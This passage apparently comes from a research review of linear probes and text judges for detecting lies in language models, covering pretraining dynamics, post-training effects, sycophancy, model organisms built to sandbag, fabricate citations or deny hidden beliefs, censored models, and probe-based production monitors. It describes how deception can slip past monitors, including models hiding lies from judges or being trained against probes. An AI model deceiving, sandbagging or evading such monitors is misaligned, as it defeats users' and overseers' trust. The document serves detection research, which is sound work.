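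The second step requires the model to have memorised the fact. In the experiments, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on ordinary sentences about one kind of fact at a time, also memorised the facts before true and false sequences became linearly separable.

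This suggests that a probe could fail on a weaker or less trained model either because the model has not memorised the facts or because it has memorised them but not yet developed a linear truth signal. Testing only on facts the model has memorised would rule out the first cause but not the second. The account also implies that the signal follows what is common in the training text, so it could mark a widespread misconception as true.

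### Evidence from real models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested parts of this account on Llama-3-8B. The model assigned the correct word about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, as expected if it had learned that falsehoods occur together. Adding the difference between its average activations on true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise the correct word's probability, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore did affect the output, although the test covered only one kind of fact, the languages people speak.

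They also examined saved versions, or checkpoints, of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its pretraining. Each input contained four factual statements, and the statements before the last one were either all true or all false. The probe had to tell which. Memorisation is the share of facts for which the model's most probable next word was correct:

| Training step | Memorisation | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
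| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 110,000 | 84.9% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Probing went from giving no useful signal to performing fairly well after the model received more training. The model's size and architecture, the probing method and the test data all stayed the same, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a probe can fail because a model is undertrained.

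The Pythia experiment supports the proposed mechanism less clearly. In the toy model, separation appeared long after memorisation was complete, but in Pythia separation and memorisation rose together. Ravfogel and colleagues think this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. In Pythia, the separation also emerged gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that layer normalisation produced it. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.383 when it should have been about 0.5, which suggests that the scores are noisy, so the dip at step 130,000 may just be noise.

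Truth directions from pretraining can remain useful after later training. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) studied OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. Adding a direction from one pretraining checkpoint to the instruction-tuned version raised its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 0.47 to 0.67 and made its answers only slightly less informative. It also tracked linear probes for five aspects of trustworthiness over the first 60 checkpoints.

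A stricter test of Ravfogel and colleagues' account would use only facts that the model completes correctly at every checkpoint. If the probe's AUROC still rose with training, the truth signal would be developing separately from memorisation. If it stayed flat, the improvement in Pythia would mostly come from the model completing more facts correctly.

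## Checking what post-training has changed

Developers train base models further to make them follow instructions and refuse some requests, and researchers sometimes fine-tune models to lie. To check whether a probe still works after this training, researchers can apply it unchanged to the tuned model (a frozen probe) and also fit a new probe to that model. If only the new probe works, the model still separates the two classes, but along a different direction.

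### Ordinary instruction tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested frozen truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using six sets of factual statements. Each probe was a difference of means at the last token, trained on five of the sets and tested on the sixth. These are the accuracies on the instruction-tuned versions, in percent:

| Test statements | Llama: own probe | Llama: base model's probe | Mistral: own probe | Mistral: base model's probe |
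|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Element symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The base model's probe never does more than 2.3 points worse than the tuned model's own probe, and on average it does slightly better, by 0.6 points on Llama and 1.9 on Mistral. Both probes are tested on a topic they weren't trained on, and the base model's probe may do better because its direction is less specific to the training topics.

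On cities, the probe trained on the Llama base model scored 81.1% on that model, 15 points less than on the tuned one. Tuning may have separated true and false statements more clearly along the probe's direction, or it may have shifted the scores so that its threshold fits better. AUROC would distinguish these explanations, but the study reports accuracy.

The base model's truth direction also worked for steering. Adding it to the tuned models changed their true/false answers about as much as adding their own direction did. The effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete change.

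The same study found that post-training does change the direction for refusal. The tuned Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered the rate to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction lowered it only to 95%. The method can therefore detect a direction that post-training has changed, which makes the result for truth more convincing.

The study also tested a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on example dialogues, but excluded it from these results because it performed at chance on the statements. On negated Spanish translations, for example, it gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% when the statement was false. The excluded model was the most informative case, because a model that answers badly may still separate true from false internally.

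*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without negation. Linear probes at the last prompt token detected truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models' own answers didn't reflect it, but post-training fixed those answers.

Post-training can also make answers worse. On the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers became less accurate on average after post-training. The gap between a probe's performance and that of the model's own answers can therefore differ between two models even if the probe works equally well on both.

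To locate the change, Laubrock replaced activations in one version of a model with those from another. By the middle layers, the improvement on negated statements was in the tokens after the statement, which contain the question and the cue for the answer. In earlier layers, the statement's tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. Post-training has therefore probably changed the activations that a frozen probe uses at the answer cue, so that probe needs a new test even if a probe on the statement still works.

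### When the direction moves

A probe trained on a base model can still work after post-training rotates the relevant direction. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to each developer's chat version and to a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets.

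If the direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the separation between the classes along the old probe is multiplied by cos θ, which is 0.82 at 35°. A rotation of that size would reduce a gap of 3 standard deviations between the classes' average scores to 2.46. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC would fall only from 0.983 to 0.959.

In the reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. This may be because part of the rotation is into dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis similarity corrects for this.

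The closer fine-tuning is to what a probe detects, the more it may degrade the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that frozen probes lost performance after safety fine-tuning, while new probes recovered most of it. Tuning on privacy did the most damage to probes for private information. Bakker and Louizos also found that fine-tuning on refusals degraded frozen probes for unsafe prompts. Quantization alone, which stores the weights with fewer bits, didn't cause a comparable drop.

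None of these three studies tested truth probes, but they suggest that using a frozen probe requires particular care when the new training targets the property the probe detects, for example when a lie probe is used on a model that has since been trained to lie.

### Agreeing with the user

Post-training seems to affect truth probes more when the falsehoods are sycophantic. Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain true and false statements and tested them on cases where a model gives up its own answer to agree with a supposed expert. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their chat versions. Probe directions for the two kinds of data were also less similar in the chat models. They conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

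However, post-training accounts for only about a third of the chat models' shortfall from a perfect score. The base models are already 0.26 short, and the chat models are 0.38 and 0.41 short.

The result also depends on the probe's settings. In the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models, the difference in alignment appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large weights. This penalty affects which of several possible directions logistic regression finds. In these models, post-training may have changed which direction the probe finds more easily without removing the one that works for both kinds of falsehood.

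The lies may also differ between base and chat models. The chat version of Llama 70B switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. If researchers test each model on its own switched answers, the questions differ between models. If they run both models on the same transcripts, at least one model processes answers it didn't give. Either way, AUROC could change for reasons unrelated to how the model represents sycophancy.

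Another possibility is that chat models are persuaded more often. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that switches to the expert's answer may now treat it as true, and a perfect truth probe shouldn't flag it. If post-training makes models give more weight to what users tell them, fewer of these "lies" would actually be lies, and probes would detect fewer of them.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison, though of mechanisms rather than probes. Because a base model has no chat format, the study stated the wrong answer as a plain assertion, with the same wording for the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It found that the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement already existed in the base model.

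Post-training made part of this mechanism stronger. The study measured how much individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, affect the answer. The ten strongest heads in the tuned model's early layers had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This fits a milder version of Ying and colleagues' account, in which post-training amplifies a difference that pretraining created. But it doesn't show that the amplification lowers the probe's AUROC.

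### Whether a model organism is lying

To test probes on trained lying, researchers need a model that outputs a statement it believes is false. Fine-tuning a model to claim that the sky is green doesn't guarantee this, because the model may come to believe the claim or may learn to produce the sentence automatically.

Cooney surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For some families, the builders had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One team wrote that its models, which underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A probe may fail to detect lying in such a model because the model isn't lying.

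Many of these model organisms are based on Llama-3.3-70B, whose descriptions of itself are also unreliable. Cooney asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, and it said it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Asking Llama about its hidden behaviour is therefore a poor way to establish what it believes.

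Cooney built new organisms from those two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. The seven types include a model that secretly assumes the user is female, one that fabricates citations about AI safety, and one that deliberately fails mathematics questions in English. One type didn't lie consistently enough on Qwen3.5, which left 13 organisms. The procedure was:

1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies.
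2. Collect replies to about 2,000 generated questions and some ordinary trivia questions, and have GPT-5.5 make small corrections.
3. Discard the replies where the reasoning shows no clear sign of the hidden belief.
4. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining replies.
5. Test the model on new tasks where the belief matters but the question doesn't mention it.

One such task for the gender organisms is to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms used the gender they had learned in 60% of these tests on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. An earlier organism that was supposed to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

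These tests make it more likely that the organisms are lying, but don't prove it. The written reasoning was part of the training data, so a model could reproduce it without relying on it. Cooney also kept only replies with readable signs of the belief, which favours detectors that read the reasoning. This is partly why a judge that read it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms.

### Probes on trained lies

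The activation probes did much worse. Cooney compared them on trivia lies told under a system prompt, on the trained organisms, and in a control where an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B received the gender organisms' system prompts without fine-tuning. The first and last rows are medians.

| Lies | Apollo: balanced accuracy | Apollo: AUROC | Did-You-Lie: balanced accuracy | Did-You-Lie: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
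| Prompted, about trivia | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Prompted, about the user's gender | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Trained, all organisms | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Cooney trained new probes on every model organism, so frozen probe weights can't explain the drop. But the training data was still prompted honesty and deception, so the test measures how well the probes transfer from prompted lies to trained ones.

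The drop may be larger than the table shows, because the trivia figures are close to the medians for all 31 models in Cooney's larger comparison, while both probes averaged about 0.90 on the two Qwen models the organisms were built from.

Part of the loss is due to the threshold. The two probes have the same median AUROC on the organisms but quite different balanced accuracies. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the class averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart. The best threshold, halfway between them, would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Did-You-Lie is close to this, but Apollo is 0.16 below it. A better threshold might recover roughly half of Apollo's fall from 0.85.

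Even a well-placed threshold can cause such a loss. If Cooney's threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, also flagged 1% of the organisms' honest answers, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about 8.5% of the lies, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

In the prompted control, Apollo was at chance on gender lies even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't explain its failure there. It probably doesn't detect this kind of lie, in which the model denies knowing something about the user instead of giving a wrong fact. Did-You-Lie worked well on the prompted gender lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in performance on the trained versions.

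That conclusion is limited because the control covers only one of the two Qwen models and only the gender organisms, so it doesn't show why the probes struggled with invented citations or deliberate mathematics errors. The control also differs from the trained organisms in more than training, because its prompt states the user's gender, whereas a trained organism has to rely on its weights for that information.

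Wrong labels could explain some of the drop too. If a share q of the supposed lies are really reflexes that look honest to the probe, its AUROC becomes

(1 − q) × A + q × 0.5

where A is the AUROC on real lies. For Did-You-Lie to fall from 0.87 to 0.75 in this way, q would have to be about a third. Cooney's checks make such a high share unlikely, but a smaller one would still lower the score.

Fine-tuning may also have changed the activation that Did-You-Lie uses, which comes from the token where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The organisms learned to deny their hidden behaviour when asked, and this training could have this effect even if their representation of the original lie stayed the same. Comparing a probe on the lie itself with one on the denial, both trained on the same data, would test this.

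### Models tuned on wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports almost perfect scores on models trained to give false answers. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, with the same training settings and amount of data.

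Linear probes then distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers of the Llama, Qwen and two Gemma 2 models, and 0.9997 at layer 23 of Pythia-1.4B. Before fine-tuning, the best probes for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers had scored only 0.72 to 0.84.

A control experiment shows why this isn't good evidence of a lie signal. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. From the first layer onward, a probe distinguished those versions with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently changes the activations enough for a probe to distinguish the versions, whatever the training data contained.

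Zolfaghari argues that the honesty direction is largely separate from this mark, because its average cosine similarity with the control direction was below 0.05. But this doesn't rule out that the probe mainly detects which model it is applied to, because each pair of fine-tuned models may differ along its own direction. The difference between the two control models could then be almost at right angles to the difference between the honest and dishonest models, even if neither difference had anything to do with honesty.

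The transfer results fit this explanation. The probes for four of the models also scored at least 0.993 on MMLU exam questions, as expected if they detected only the model version. Pythia's scored 0.913, but Pythia also had fewer training examples, a lower learning rate and fewer trainable parts, so the difference can't be attributed to the architecture.

On reworded questions, the probes' scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on all five models. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions. The drop is surprising if the probes detect the model version, since rewording a question doesn't change the version. Another possible explanation is a change in the fine-tuned models themselves. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and may have used different fine-tuning settings for the rewording test, and a probe that detected one pair of fine-tuned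 models would probably fail on another pair.

The study also found that effective rank, roughly the number of directions along which activations vary, differed between model families. It stayed above 60 in every layer of both Gemma 2 models, but fell to about 1.1 in some layers of Llama and Qwen and to 2.6 in Pythia. The difference had little effect on probing, since Gemma, Llama and Qwen all reached an AUROC of 1.000. It may not come from fine-tuning, because a few entries with very large values can also make activations look almost one-dimensional. Testing whether fine-tuning caused it requires measuring effective rank in the untuned models too.

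### Censored models

Developers can also train models to give false answers for reasons other than testing lie detectors. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 test questions and compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts extracted from an uncensored model's answers.

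There is good evidence that the models store many of the facts they deny. They sometimes state these facts correctly. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored ones also raised the share of facts it stated over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The additional facts must already have been in the model, because the training data did not contain them.

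The probes were logistic regressions trained on 306 pairs of conversations. The assistant's reply was the same in both conversations of a pair, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe detected false answers about as well as the model itself did when asked to judge them as if another model had written them. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe did worse than this baseline.

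The true and false answers came from the same model, so traces of fine-tuning can't explain these results. The probe must have responded to something in the answers, which could be their falsehood, evasive wording or the style of official statements. The labels also combine truth with completeness, because an answer counted as truthful only if it mentioned more than half of the relevant facts and contradicted none. Training a text-only classifier on the same data would help show whether the probe relies on wording.

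The training data also contained no censored subjects, but Casademunt and colleagues chose the probe's layer and the wording of its training instructions using answers to ten separate development questions and two other datasets. The result therefore doesn't show how well a probe would work if it were chosen without any examples of censorship.

Asking these models about their own honesty gave less consistent results. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer had contained inaccurate or biased statements, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. It classified the answers well when they appeared to come from another model. A probe that relies on a follow-up question could have the same problem.

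These probes worked on the censored answers, while the Apollo probe failed on Cooney's organisms, although both use contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The censored answers are false statements about the world, like the ones the probes' training instructions asked for, whereas Cooney's organisms mostly lie about themselves or about what they know. The Apollo probe also failed on prompted lies about the user's gender, so the subject of a lie may matter as much as whether it came from a prompt or from training.

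### What a matched comparison requires

To show that a training recipe changed a probe's performance, researchers need two models that differ only in that part of the recipe. Most of the available comparisons differ in other ways too:

| Comparison | Other differences |
|---|---|
| Base and chat models (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) | All the other data and stages in the developer's post-training |
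| Sycophancy in base and chat models (Ying and colleagues) | The same, and possibly which answers count as lies |
| Prompted and trained gender lies (Cooney) | Whether the secret is in the prompt |
| Models tuned on right and wrong answers (Zolfaghari) | The mark left by each fine-tuning run |
| True and false answers from a censored model (Casademunt and colleagues) | No uncensored version of the same model for comparison |

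Laubrock compared more closely matched models, but studied authorship instead of truth. All the models received the same fine-tuning data, and some also received 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news texts written by people and by AI. The extra examples improved the models' answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. The results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. A small addition to the fine-tuning data can therefore reverse a model's answers on some kinds of text while barely changing a probe's results.

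For lying, the most closely matched comparison is the secret-bit game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. An apparent effect of reward training disappeared once the models' behaviour matched, though their training still differed in other ways.

A better experiment would combine these controls:

1. Start every model from the same base weights, and use the same questions, amount of data and number of training steps. Change only the replies that teach the behaviour.
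2. Train several models with each recipe, using different random seeds. Fit the probe on some of them and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by recognising one fine-tuning run.
3. Include models fine-tuned on unrelated data to measure what fine-tuning does by itself.
4. Run all the models on the same text as well as on their own replies, and compare only cases where they behave as intended.
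5. Test both the frozen probe and a new one.

Zolfaghari's study meets most of the first requirement and includes a version of the third. However, it repeated the training with different seeds only for Gemma-2-2B, and its main results don't include a test of a probe on a separately trained pair. The studies of instruction tuning and sycophancy used models that developers had already released, so they couldn't control how the models were trained. Their results show whether a probe works on those models, but not which part of the training was responsible.

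These comparisons also leave out training that uses the probe's score, for example to reward a model for replies that the probe doesn't flag. Such training can change what the probe detects, so earlier results for the probe may no longer apply.

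## Deciding whether a probe can serve as a monitor

A monitor is a detector that runs while people use a model and triggers an action with each alarm, such as blocking the reply or sending it to a reviewer. A probe that does well on a test set can still fail as a monitor, mostly because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless.

### Probes in production

Several AI developers already run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of its defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists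 activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, automated investigation and human response.

The main advantage of using a probe as a monitor is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, with almost no extra computation. But a probe's effect on speed isn't always negligible. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, found that with 64 simultaneous users, a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own.

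These successes are only weak evidence that lie probes will work. A request for malware is harmful regardless of what the model believes, so developers can label it from the text. The best production probes also aren't linear. Google's selected probe uses attention to weight the tokens, and Beam's is a small recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

### Most alarms are false when lies are rare

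Let π be the share of messages that are lies, d the share of lies that the probe catches and f the share of honest messages that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies on a role-playing dataset. After Cooney corrected the probe's threshold, it caught 73.2% with a 1% false alarm rate. The table shows what these rates would mean for a million messages with one lie per thousand.

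| Lies caught | Honest messages flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 96% | 1% | 960 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 73.2% | 0.1% | 732 | 999 | 42% |

Even if the probe caught every lie, ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more lies, but a stricter threshold also catches fewer lies, so this probe probably can't achieve the results in the last row.

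Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. Alfano and colleagues note that zero alarms in 3,217 harmless sessions are compatible with a true rate of 0.12%. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 1,200 false alarms, more than the number of lies.

False alarms do less harm if they only trigger a second check. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first classifier that uses little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them, so it can flag more traffic. Suppose the probe in the first row sends its 10,722 alarms to a judge that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest messages. If the judge's errors are independent of the probe's, about 695 true alarms and 500 false ones remain, so 58% of the remaining alarms are correct. The judge checks only about 1% of the traffic, but it cannot catch the 268 lies that the probe missed.

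Kramár and colleagues tested such a combination for detecting cyberattacks. They sent the 8% of requests for which the probe's scores were least certain to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### How thresholds go wrong

Cooney corrected an error in how the threshold was set. The original threshold was the 99th percentile of single-token scores pooled from all the ordinary replies, instead of the 99th percentile of reply averages. The correction lowered detection, so the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. This is surprising, because averages usually vary less than single scores, which would make the original threshold too high. Differences in reply length could explain it. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens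 that all score below 1, and the other two have five tokens that all score 3. The short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is below 1. Both short replies average 3, so the probe flags 2% of ordinary replies instead of 1%.

Cooney adds that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves found that threshold selection was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly changed how many lies the probe caught.

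A correctly calculated threshold can still be wrong for the traffic where the probe will run. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a mixed validation set, then applied it unchanged to new harmless sessions. The share flagged depended heavily on the source, although only SWE-chat was missing from the validation mixture:

| Source of harmless sessions | Share flagged |
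|---|---|
| SWE-chat, real coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Sessions generated by automated attack testing | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 19.30% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but the differences among the other figures are large. On ordinary coding work, a lower threshold would catch more attacks with an acceptable rate of false alarms. But it would disrupt security professionals even more, because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

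The threshold also has to be calibrated on the unit that someone acts on, such as a single message or a whole session. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of 200-message sessions (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session, Alfano and colleagues calibrated on whole sessions.

### Long conversations and harmless look-alikes

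Kramár and colleagues tested probes on several kinds of text that differed from the training data. One linear probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt, and another used the highest value of a moving average. The table compares these two probes' errors with those of the attention probe that Google selected for further experiments.

| Error | Linear, average | Linear, highest moving average | Attention probe |
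|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

The two linear probes perform similarly on attacks in short prompts. In long prompts, the averaging probe misses nearly every attack because the attack is a tiny part of the text. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Using the highest token score instead of the average fixes this, but the probe then flags three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. A lie probe that averages over a reply could fail in the same way on a long report with one false sentence.

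A probe should be tested separately on harmless text that resembles what it is meant to detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that look for instructions an attacker has hidden in the text a model processes. Adding harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data cut the false-alarm rate on such counterparts from 57% to 22% in applications not seen in training.

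The new training data's effect on detection depended on the model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the harmless twins, the new probe caught clearly more attacks than the old one on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, about as many on gpt-oss and slightly fewer on two Nemotron models. Both probes did poorly on Qwen3.5. A training set that improves a monitor on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

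### Inversions across datasets

In the Aletheia's Quest contest, EleutherAI's team trained more than ten linear probes, most of them differences of means. The probes often did well on the development data but fell towards chance or inverted on the leaderboard. Afterwards, the team ran five fixed probes on deception datasets that covered factual lies, denied knowledge, secret-keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Every probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one.

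A search this large is likely to turn up some apparent inversions by chance. Running five useless probes on all 28 datasets in the full collection would give 140 results, and about three or four of them would look like inversions at the usual 5% significance level. Large inversions that reappear on new examples are much stronger evidence. The secret-bit game and the persona tests both produced AUROCs far below 0.5.

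A monitor that inverts on only some kinds of text needs a rule for when to use the probe, because reversing all the scores would make it fail on the other kinds. EleutherAI's final entry included one linear probe, and used it only when the transcript contained tool use and a text-only judge had found no factual claims to check. The team trained that probe on cases where the model had been told to lie, comparing replies in which it lied with honest ones. The instruction to lie was therefore the same in both classes.

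### What a judge can detect from text

Text-only judges did nearly as well as methods with access to activations. EleutherAI's entries reached a mean AUROC of 0.945 with access to the model's internals and 0.926 without. The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, which is much smaller than any of the suspect models. The text-only method worked as follows:

1. Hide the suspect's last reply and have the judge answer the user's question itself.
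2. Have the judge rewrite the reply as a list of factual claims, without any persona or hedging.
3. Ask the judge whether the reply is honest or deceptive, then ask again with the two options in the opposite order.

The entry with access to internals used the same method and added two signals. One was the linear probe. For the other, the team showed the suspect model its own conversation as if it were someone else's, asked whether the reply was honest, and used the probability the model gave to "no". With both signals added, the gain of 0.019 can't be credited to the probe. The effect also varied by model. On the Notus set, access to internals raised AUROC from 0.872 to 0.932 on Qwen but lowered it from 0.923 to 0.905 on Nemotron. The team had tried many detectors on the validation sets used for all these scores, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

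A judge can sometimes detect a lie even when the reply contains no clue, because different models can answer many of the same questions. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered 60 of them correctly in all five attempts and the other 60 wrongly in all five. The team paired every question with the same reply, an apology and a statement that the model didn't know the answer. That reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest.

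Three judges distinguished the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question predicted the group better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among only the questions a judge could answer, or only those it couldn't, the judge did no better than chance. The judges apparently used their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's.

This should fail whenever the two models' knowledge differs. If developers have removed a fact from the suspect model, the judge will mistake real ignorance for a lie. A judge with less knowledge than the suspect will miss denials of specialist knowledge. If both models have learned the same misconception, the judge may flag a correct answer. Shared knowledge also doesn't help with lies about the suspect's own goals or actions. In EleutherAI's controls, judges did no better than chance on denials about the model itself that had no outside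 answer to check.

Comparing a reply with the facts also can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. The team prompted the judge to call a reply deceptive if any confident claim in it was false. This works well when the suspect can answer the test questions, but in ordinary use it would flag many honest mistakes.

Whether a judge beats a probe depends on the model. In Cooney's comparison on prompted lies, GPT-5.5 Pro read each model's written reasoning and its answer. It had a higher balanced accuracy than the Apollo probe on every model except four older ones:

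| Model | Apollo probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The four older models write no separate reasoning, so the judge had much less to read. Its untuned cutoff may also have hurt its performance, since Cooney counted a reply as a lie only if the judge rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. In Aletheia's Quest, a different judge ranked Gemma 3 27B's replies in the Iris set with an AUROC of 0.949, so text alone can reveal many of that model's lies. Beating one judge with an untuned cutoff therefore doesn't show that activations are necessary.

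### Fine-tuned detectors have the same weakness

Detectors other than linear probes can also transfer poorly. In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues reported on Gemma 3 models they had fine-tuned to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies and half honest replies, and covered half of the lie types. The tests covered the remaining types.

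The detectors' AUROC fell from 0.95 on familiar types of deception to about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Detectors transferred best between similar types. For example, training on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII text helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretending to lack an ability.

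Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. A prompted large model is therefore an important baseline, but the comparison isn't exact because each model judged its own lies, and some models' lies may be easier to spot.

The labels may also favour judges that read text. GPT-5 reviewed the labels using the transcripts and background information, and changed about a quarter of them. A prompted model that judges text much as GPT-5 does would score well even where both are wrong. When a model defended its own earlier answer, 46% of the labels were unstable. Checks against a human annotator covered only about ten examples per category.

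### When activations are worth using

Probes use little compute, and they don't depend on what the model writes. A judge that reads a model's reasoning can catch deception only if the reasoning shows it. Cooney didn't ask the models to hide their lies from the judge, and warns that more capable models may be better at hiding them. A probe might still detect a hidden lie, although training a model against the probe could remove this advantage.

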